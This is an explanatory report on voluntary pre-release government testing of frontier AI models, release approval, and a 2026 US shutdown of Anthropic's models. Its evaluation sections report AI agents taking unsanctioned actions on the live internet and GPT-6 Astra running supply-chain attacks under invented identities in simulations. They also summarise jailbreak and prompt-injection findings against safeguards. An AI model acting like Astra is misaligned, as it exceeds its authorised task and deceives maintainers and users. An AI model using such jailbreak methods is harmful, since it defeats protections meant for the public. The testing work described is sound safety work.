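# Voluntary Pre-Release Testing of AI Models and Mandatory Release Approval

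## What separates testing a model from approving its release?

In pre-release testing, people outside the company that built a new AI model evaluate it before the public can use it. The United States and Britain each run a government institute for this purpose, and several private evaluators do similar work. Release approval requires a developer to get an authority's consent before releasing a model. Medicines reach the market this way, and writers on AI policy often call the AI equivalent a release gate or licensing. Developers and testers still arrange most pre-release testing of AI by agreement, and the developer alone decides what to do with the results.

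The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned its behavior from data. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions or operate a web browser without a separate design for each task. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, a study of whether drug-style approval would suit AI, list four usual traits of frontier systems: general-purpose functions, costly research and development, capabilities that people can misuse, and risks to society at large. Misuse is the main reason governments want to examine these models early, because a model that helps a bank find security flaws in its software can also help a thief find them.

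### What release covers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. This covers steps with very different consequences. A developer may first give a model to a few chosen partners, then open it to the public through a website or a programming interface. In both cases the model can stay on the developer's computers, so the developer can tighten filters, cut off a user or shut the service down. Publishing the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, ends that control. Anyone who downloads them can copy, retrain and share the model where the developer can't monitor it, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains.

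A developer can take these steps on different dates for a single model. The Chinese developer Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model to users as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Even then, few people could run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 specialized chips. A law on release therefore has to specify which step it means. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary American testing framework in 2026. Its window of up to 30 days ends at release to "other trusted partners", in the words of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rather than at the public launch.

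Developers can use a model internally before they release it, and a rule that takes effect at launch does not cover that use. They already use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore includes among its research priorities ways to make outside authorities aware of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds.

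### Who tests, and for what

The American institute, CAISI, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. It tests models under voluntary agreements, has a budget of $10 million a year, and has no permanent leader, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

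Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after launch but has no legal power to make companies share them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

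Both institutes look mainly for capabilities that could do large-scale harm. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's public description, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. In practice, testers ask whether a model can break into a computer network unaided or coach an untrained person through making a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

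Testers also look for early signs of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. UK AISI measures how well models can do things that would make this easier, such as copying themselves, conducting AI research or evading oversight.

### Five arrangements, in order of force

Suppose a developer plans to release a model to the public in six weeks. Its security engineers have removed the model's safety training and run it 200 times against a simulated water-treatment plant, and in four runs it took over the plant's control software. The engineers also know a way around the safety training, so a patient attacker could get the same result from the public version. Only five people at the company know this. At that 2% success rate, an outside tester who tried the same attack 20 times would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it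 succeed (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

What happens next depends on which of five arrangements is in force.

| Arrangement | Must the developer submit the model? | Who decides on release? | If testers have reached no view by launch day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory testing | No | The developer | The developer may launch |
| Advisory testing under informal pressure | No, though refusal may have a price | The developer, knowing what officials want | The developer may launch, at the risk of displeasing officials |
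| Mandatory testing without veto | Yes | The developer | The developer may launch once it has met its legal duty |
| Release unless the government objects in time | Yes | The developer, unless the government objects by a deadline | The developer may launch when the deadline passes |
| Release approval | Yes | The authority | The launch waits |

With advisory testing, the developer can submit the model to CAISI, to UK AISI or to nobody. If it submits the model and the engineers mention the water plant, the tester can reproduce the attack and suggest a fix. The company can then fix the model, delay the launch or release it anyway. If it submits the model to nobody, the five employees remain the only people who know about the attack. Developers do sometimes bypass a tester. The American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed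 the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

Officials can use informal pressure to delay a release without changing the law. An official who hears of the flaw, from the tester or from someone in the company, may ask the developer to hold the model back. The developer may refuse, but it may also want government contracts or the government's goodwill on another matter. Such pressure can also give testers access to models or take it away. The clearest recent case concerned the sharing of models, not their release. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It needed no statute to do this. Britain regained access only after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, when Washington reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses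 course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) also covers the reversal.

Mandatory testing without a veto guarantees that the government sees the model. Whether officials also see the water-plant result depends on whether the engineers wrote it down and whether the law requires the developer to hand over that kind of record. The company can still release the model when it likes. Officials who know of the flaw can warn water utilities, publish what they found or pressure the company. Carpenter and Ezell stress that governments can require testing or disclosure without any approval step. Their American example is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which required developers to report certain test results to regulators. That requirement was somewhat weaker than a duty to submit the model itself.

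A deadline for objections gives the government power to stop a launch, but only if it objects in time. For example, the government might have 30 days to object after a developer submits its model. Officials who learn of a flaw on day 20 can still stop the launch, but if they learn of it on day 31, they can no longer do so under this arrangement. The American framework under Executive Order 14409 has a similar time limit, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the review as voluntary, so the framework is an advisory arrangement.

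Under release approval, a developer must satisfy the authority before releasing a model. Silence or a doubtful result therefore holds the model back, whereas if the authority had to object by a deadline, either would let the release go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it goes further, then uses the data to decide whether it may. Under the staged plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), companies would begin by sharing their own test results, independent bodies would later run tests, and regulators could in time decide whether to authorize deployment. A regulator who was not satisfied could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of simply refusing.

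So an authority can insist on a repair if it hears about the water plant, but otherwise it may well approve the model, and its official decision would then reassure the utilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has been wary of giving that sort of reassurance. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which its staff wrote in 2024, says the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe.

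### The parts of candor

In every version of the story, much depends on whether what five employees know reaches the tester. Candor here means being willing to look for, record and share unfavorable safety information, early and in full. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what outside evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time. A finer division is useful here because a developer can provide one part freely but little of another.

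Early access is the easiest part to measure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. If testing starts earlier, though, the developer may keep changing the model and launch something different from what the testers saw.

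Testers also need a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with some of its protections removed. When a public model refuses to help with an attack, testers can't tell from the refusal whether it has the skill to help. UK AISI calls access to such a copy essential for measuring a model's full capabilities, and according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide one to CAISI. A company that sent only the public version of our imaginary model would not be lying, but testers would have to defeat its safeguards before they could start testing it on the water plant. The company also has a legitimate reason to hesitate, because a leak of the reduced-safeguard copy could do serious damage.

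Candor also includes sharing the developer's own worst results. A company may offer only a yes-or-no assurance, as OpenAI did when it told the nonprofit evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal ones, or it may hand over full internal reports and the transcripts of attempts to break the model. Charnock and colleagues warn about developers who report only results obtained with safeguards switched on, which can make a system look safer than it is. A developer can share its worst results only if it tests enough to find them. If the engineers had stopped after 20 runs, they would probably have had no water-plant result to report.

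Engineers' time may matter as much as documents. UK AISI asks for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the staff who have the most experience evaluating the model. A remark such as "give it longer, it usually gets in on the third try" could save a tester days of work. But these staff are also busy preparing the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a liaison to manage the burden, which is sensible, though testers then have to go through the liaison to reach the people who saw the model's flaws firsthand.

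In return, the tester owes the developer some openness, because a developer can do little with a verdict alone and needs to know how the attack worked. But UK AISI also keeps some information from developers. It wants to share enough for companies to fix problems without revealing its full methods, since a developer who knew the tests could prepare a model for them. It has also sought guarantees that companies will not log its test queries. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that involved national security.

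A statute can set a date for access, require a particular version of the model and list the documents a company must produce. It has much less influence over how hard a company looks for bad results or whether an engineer shares an unproven suspicion, so candor of that kind still depends on goodwill.

### The question at stake

The dispute over release approval is about whether the power to block a release prevents more harm than it causes by discouraging disclosure. The power can stop a developer who would otherwise launch a model despite a known and serious flaw, but developers who fear a refusal may hide such flaws from people who could have acted on them.

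Suppose, as an illustration, that 100 models each have one serious flaw. Under advisory testing, outside testers learn of 80 of the flaws, and developers repair 60 of those before launch. Under release approval, the authority insists on a repair for every flaw it learns of, so more flaws are repaired as long as it learns of more than 60. Disclosure could therefore fall by up to a quarter before the public was worse off. In general, the largest tolerable fall in disclosure equals the share of known flaws that developers would otherwise leave unrepaired. A veto is therefore most useful where developers often launch without repairs, and can help there even if they conceal a good deal. Where they already repair nearly everything that testers show them, it adds little, and even a small fall in disclosure is too much. This calculation leaves out the drawbacks of delay, the harm from refusing safe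 models and the flaws that developers repair without telling anyone.

It also assumes that disclosure falls, which might not happen. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a veto gives firms a reason to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually demands more proof than firms would demand of themselves. But that argument relies on formal models in which the regulator can generally see every experiment. In the water-plant case, the runs that mattered took place inside the company, and only five people saw them.

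## How does voluntary pre-release testing work, and what has it found?

Governments have been testing unreleased AI models for about three years. The British institute started between October 2023 and February 2024, according to the list of publications on the AISI website, and the American institute signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. Neither institute can stop a launch under these arrangements, so their experience shows how much developers will share when a tester's findings have no formal consequences.

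### The agreements

In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together and to share research, access to models and staff. The first American agreements with developers followed on August 29, 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding, which usually creates few enforceable duties. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the American institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. It would work with the companies to research ways of measuring and reducing risks, and would suggest safety improvements to them in close collaboration with its British partner.

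CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. These too cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and research. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's list of purposes now includes giving the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The word "safety" appears throughout the 2024 announcement but not in the new one. Britain has its own arrangements with some of the same companies, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft that UK AISI announced on the same day as CAISI's new agreements.

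According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the administration did not disclose the details of the American agreements or any controls it expected to impose in light of test results. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that companies have reason to sign because one that skipped testing would look reckless if cyberattacks followed its launch, and because voluntary testing is the most likely way to avoid a mandatory system. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) adds a commercial motive, since companies that take part help define what counts as safe AI, and talk of national security risks helps sell security products. A company can gain these benefits without volunteering its worst results.

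### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of an evaluation. It describes how UK AISI tried to get past OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May to August 2025.

Testing began before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user, in July and the model GPT-5 in August. OpenAI did not tie the testing to either date, so the testers could continue through both launches. They had far longer than the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ball and Frazier propose a standard testing period of only two or three weeks before general release.

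OpenAI first had to set up the access, and some of it needed custom engineering. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI much the same access to test its safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

| Access | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Prototype safeguards not yet in public use | Find weaknesses before the safeguards go live |
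| Copies of the model with some or all protections removed | Build an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to the protected one |
| Internal documents, such as rules on forbidden content and, at Anthropic, known flaws | Aim at likely weak points instead of searching blindly |
| Live output from the monitoring systems | See how close an attempt came to detection |
| Account bans switched off (OpenAI) | Keep attacking after behavior that would cost an ordinary user the account |

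Real attackers have none of these advantages. OpenAI points out that some of the flaws UK AISI found would have been much harder for a malicious user to discover.

The testers then looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a system to help with almost any forbidden request. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on the weaknesses they found, and met its technical staff about once a week. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. Sometimes OpenAI built a special configuration so that the testers could examine one part more closely. Some reports led to changes in the product. Others led OpenAI to change how it enforced its rules, or to give extra training to its classifiers, the programs that screen messages for dangerous content. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI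 would probably have noticed an ordinary attacker and banned the account.

CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, which matters because a realistic question about a weapon may itself be secret. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, and the National Institutes of Health.

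Publication is the least settled step. NIST's two announcements contain no rule on who may publish the results, or when. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, but the public can read only a few. CAISI and UK AISI published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. CAISI has also published a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other systems, which did not require a developer's cooperation because anyone can download the model.

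The published cases may not be typical, because developers have more reason to write about flaws they fixed quickly than about flaws that were still there when they released the model.

### Flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the two institutes on September 12, 2025. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws because other parts of the product would block them. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which text planted by an outsider takes control of an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

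CAISI used early access to learn how ChatGPT Agent worked, but it attacked the released version. Early access therefore helped the testers but gave them no chance to catch the flaws before launch. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, but the public was exposed to them from launch until then.

Anthropic had the institutes attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The institutes tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and continued afterwards. Testers could get material past the classifiers with a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Other attacks hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into innocent-looking fragments. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one.

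Anthropic patched the false-review trick. In response to another universal jailbreak, it redesigned its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left similar ones open. It doesn't mention postponing a launch. It also doesn't give success rates or say which flaws the testers found before release and which after, so an outsider can't tell how much danger the early testing prevented.

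The testers have endorsed these accounts but added little detail. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details unavailable to the public. NIST credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". Both institutes refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings. The evidence that developers fix the flaws testers show them is therefore good, but it comes from cases the developers were willing to describe.

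### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Capability tests give a developer less to fix. In April 2026, UK AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a long cyberattack without human help. Its simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete it.

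Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. UK AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that point, so the result also depends on the limit.

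The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, nobody defended the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but it could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which was built around industrial equipment.

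These limits did not last long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. An evaluation applies to the version tested, and the developer may have a more capable one a month later.

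Anthropic itself decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It shared the model with about 50 organizations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. Ball and Frazier note that some people dismissed this as publicity and that outside testing then supported Anthropic's findings. The test made the decision more credible, but nobody has shown that it caused the decision. The White House did try to influence who got the model by opposing Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organizations. It cited national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve the government as well.

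UK AISI advised organizations that might be attacked to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs. If given early enough for people to act, such advice can reduce the harm from a launch without delaying it.

UK AISI also warned that undefended simulations would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Its later simulation, Zero Energy, is harder because the designers did not deliberately leave a way in. UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on December 1, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the model broke in on all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and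 there was still no security team defending against it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start.

### Attacks outside the assigned task

UK AISI tested whether an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack. It was concerned about this because of an earlier cyber evaluation, in which it ran one challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The incident gives developers another reason, besides the risk of leaks, to hesitate to hand over a version with reduced safeguards.

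UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of the model before its public release. The testers turned off its cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt if nothing intervened, and asked it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. They used other AI models to simulate everything it interacted with, so none of its actions could reach the outside world.

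Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks corrupt software that other people build into their own. Astra typically wrote malicious code for an outside open-source project and submitted it for human review under invented identities. In some runs it sent harmless contributions first, or used other fake accounts to post supportive comments. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, though it faced a smaller set of tests.

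Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, the testers told Astra plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that full attacks then fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, but received only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes took as permission.

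The main doubt about the result is that Astra may have recognized the simulation and therefore attacked more freely than it would in the real world, which would make the 29.2% figure too high. But the earlier incident on the live internet makes it hard to dismiss the behavior as a product of simulation alone.

By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more inclined to act as its developer intends. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehavior and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse in a hacking exercise where an attack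 on an outsider looks useful. A reader who saw only the coding comparison would miss the second possibility, and testing for it is one of the most useful things an outside tester can do.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. It added monitoring for misbehavior whenever the public version uses tools. According to the system card, OpenAI did this because of its internal experience with Astra. Its safety overview does not attribute any change to UK AISI's test. UK AISI published its 32-page report on September 28, 25 days after the launch.

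### Short, late and refused access

NIST's announcements set no minimum testing period, so testers have to negotiate how long they get. Testers may also get no access at all, as happened to UK AISI when the White House intervened in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on September 25 that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. UK AISI could not require Anthropic to submit it, even though the institute had already found serious problems in Anthropic's models.

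The American program has little more legal backing. Neither NIST announcement mentions any power to delay a launch or to make a company publish results. Ball and Frazier, writing before the executive order of June 2026, looked for a law that would let the president require testing and found none that fitted well. The closest was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information from companies, but mainly to find weak points in the supply of goods the country would need in an emergency. SecureWorld adds that CAISI lacks permanent legal standing. A future administration could therefore rewrite the agreements again or let them lapse.

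Ball and Frazier would rather use test results to prepare for a launch than to prevent it. If CAISI found that a model endangered important computer systems, it would alert CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA could then pay for emergency help to state and local governments, businesses and others if its director judged that a significant incident was likely to happen imminently. For this to work, developers must share bad news weeks before release and trust the agencies to keep it secret. Ball and Frazier warn that companies will stop cooperating if they expect leaks.

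Such secrecy protects a developer while it fixes a flaw, but in the United States the testing rules are now secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it. Outsiders therefore could not check what officials had asked of a developer or whether it had followed the framework.

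## Is American pre-release testing still voluntary?

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, described something close to release approval. He said the administration was studying an executive order on AI models that might create security weaknesses. Such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that the vetting system was meant to protect business and government networks.

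The administration also considered making companies share their models with the government before general release, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Both ideas met opposition from the technology industry and other parts of the White House. The order President Trump signed four weeks after Hassett's remark made testing voluntary. Ten days later, the government forced an American developer to withdraw a model that federal testers had already examined.

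Whether American testing is still voluntary depends on what a developer could have refused at each stage of 2026, and at what price.

### What the June order set up

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, gave federal agencies 60 days to work with developers to design a voluntary framework, develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

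Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government up to 30 days' access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will receive the model next. Early access for partners is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also calls for safeguards against leaks, rogue insiders and misuse of the developer's intellectual property.

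Because the benchmark is secret, a developer may be unable to tell whether its model is covered without asking, and asking reveals what it is building. The order does not mention CAISI, which had the most experience testing unreleased models for the government. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role.

The White House included a clause to settle the question Hassett had raised. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause covers only that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Developers could therefore rely on the order not to create a power to block releases, but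 they had no assurance that the government would not find one elsewhere.

The order sets no penalty for declining to take part, so on paper a developer could refuse. A commentary at Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that the order nevertheless laid the groundwork for a mandatory system, because a government needs a way to measure when a model has become dangerous before it can require review. The author regretted that the administration would not make the review binding.

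### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners, who were to use it to defend computer systems. The framework under the new order did not exist yet, but Anthropic had already done much of what a voluntary system involves. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic worked with the US government, UK AISI and several private organizations in the weeks before launch to attack Fable's safeguards. Together with Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours on this and found no universal jailbreak.

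Researchers at Amazon found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, Fortune (2026) reported, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

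On the morning of Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), but failed. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

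Anthropic was free to refuse the morning's request, and it did. It had no such freedom with the evening's directive, which took effect immediately.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. No developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak, so Anthropic also argued that a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases across the industry. It said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, but that this action did not qualify.

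Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tested, from three developers, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defense, but they are specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to repeat.

The government gave no detailed public explanation at the time. The fullest account came from David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had broken the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal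 analysis written three days after the shutdown, quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic has made the stronger public case about severity, but largely because only it has described its tests. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and some observers suspected retaliation. But both accounts are consistent with the sequence that matters most for voluntariness, in which officials asked first, the developer declined, and a binding order followed within hours.

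### The terms of return

Access came back in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. The letter exempted no one from the controls on Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

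In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's specialists thought highly of safeguards that other officials had considered too weak to leave in place.

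Lutnick's June 30 letter attached conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed.

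On the same day, Anthropic promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will also assign technical staff to work beside the government's testers, provide a significant amount of computing power for testing and research, tell the government about significant jailbreaks, and send it threat reports before publishing them. Statutes have trouble securing several of these kinds of cooperation, such as engineers' time. Anthropic presented the promises as an extension of nearly two years of voluntary work, but it made them as the government was lifting an order that had taken Anthropic's best product off the market.

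OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure. It limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on June 26. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter account of the episode, calls the preview "government-mandated", but Sobhan describes a request, which a developer has a legal right to refuse. OpenAI made its decision two weeks after its main rival had refused and lost its newest models. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that the risk of the government turning off a company's models would be a concern in such a sale.

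### Which law lets a president do this?

Five weeks before the shutdown, Ball and Frazier wrote that they had found no statute well suited to compelling tests. They considered the Defense Production Act (DPA), which President Biden had relied on for his reporting requirement; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of many American sanctions; and the Communications Act of 1934. They thought courts would probably reject the stretched readings that the last two would need. They did not consider export control law.

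| Law | What it allows | Difficulty in using it to control AI models |
|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | Making companies accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense | Vetting a commercial model has little direct connection to a specific defense effort |
| DPA, Title III | Loan guarantees and grants for producing critical goods | It offers incentives and cannot compel a test |
| DPA, Title VII | Collecting information from companies, including by inspecting their records and property | Its usual purpose is to find weak points in supply chains |
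| IEEPA | Restricting transactions in which foreigners have an interest | It exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Requiring a license to export sensitive technology | Using a model over the internet may not be an export |

Under the export rules, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had not used one so broadly before. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access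 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

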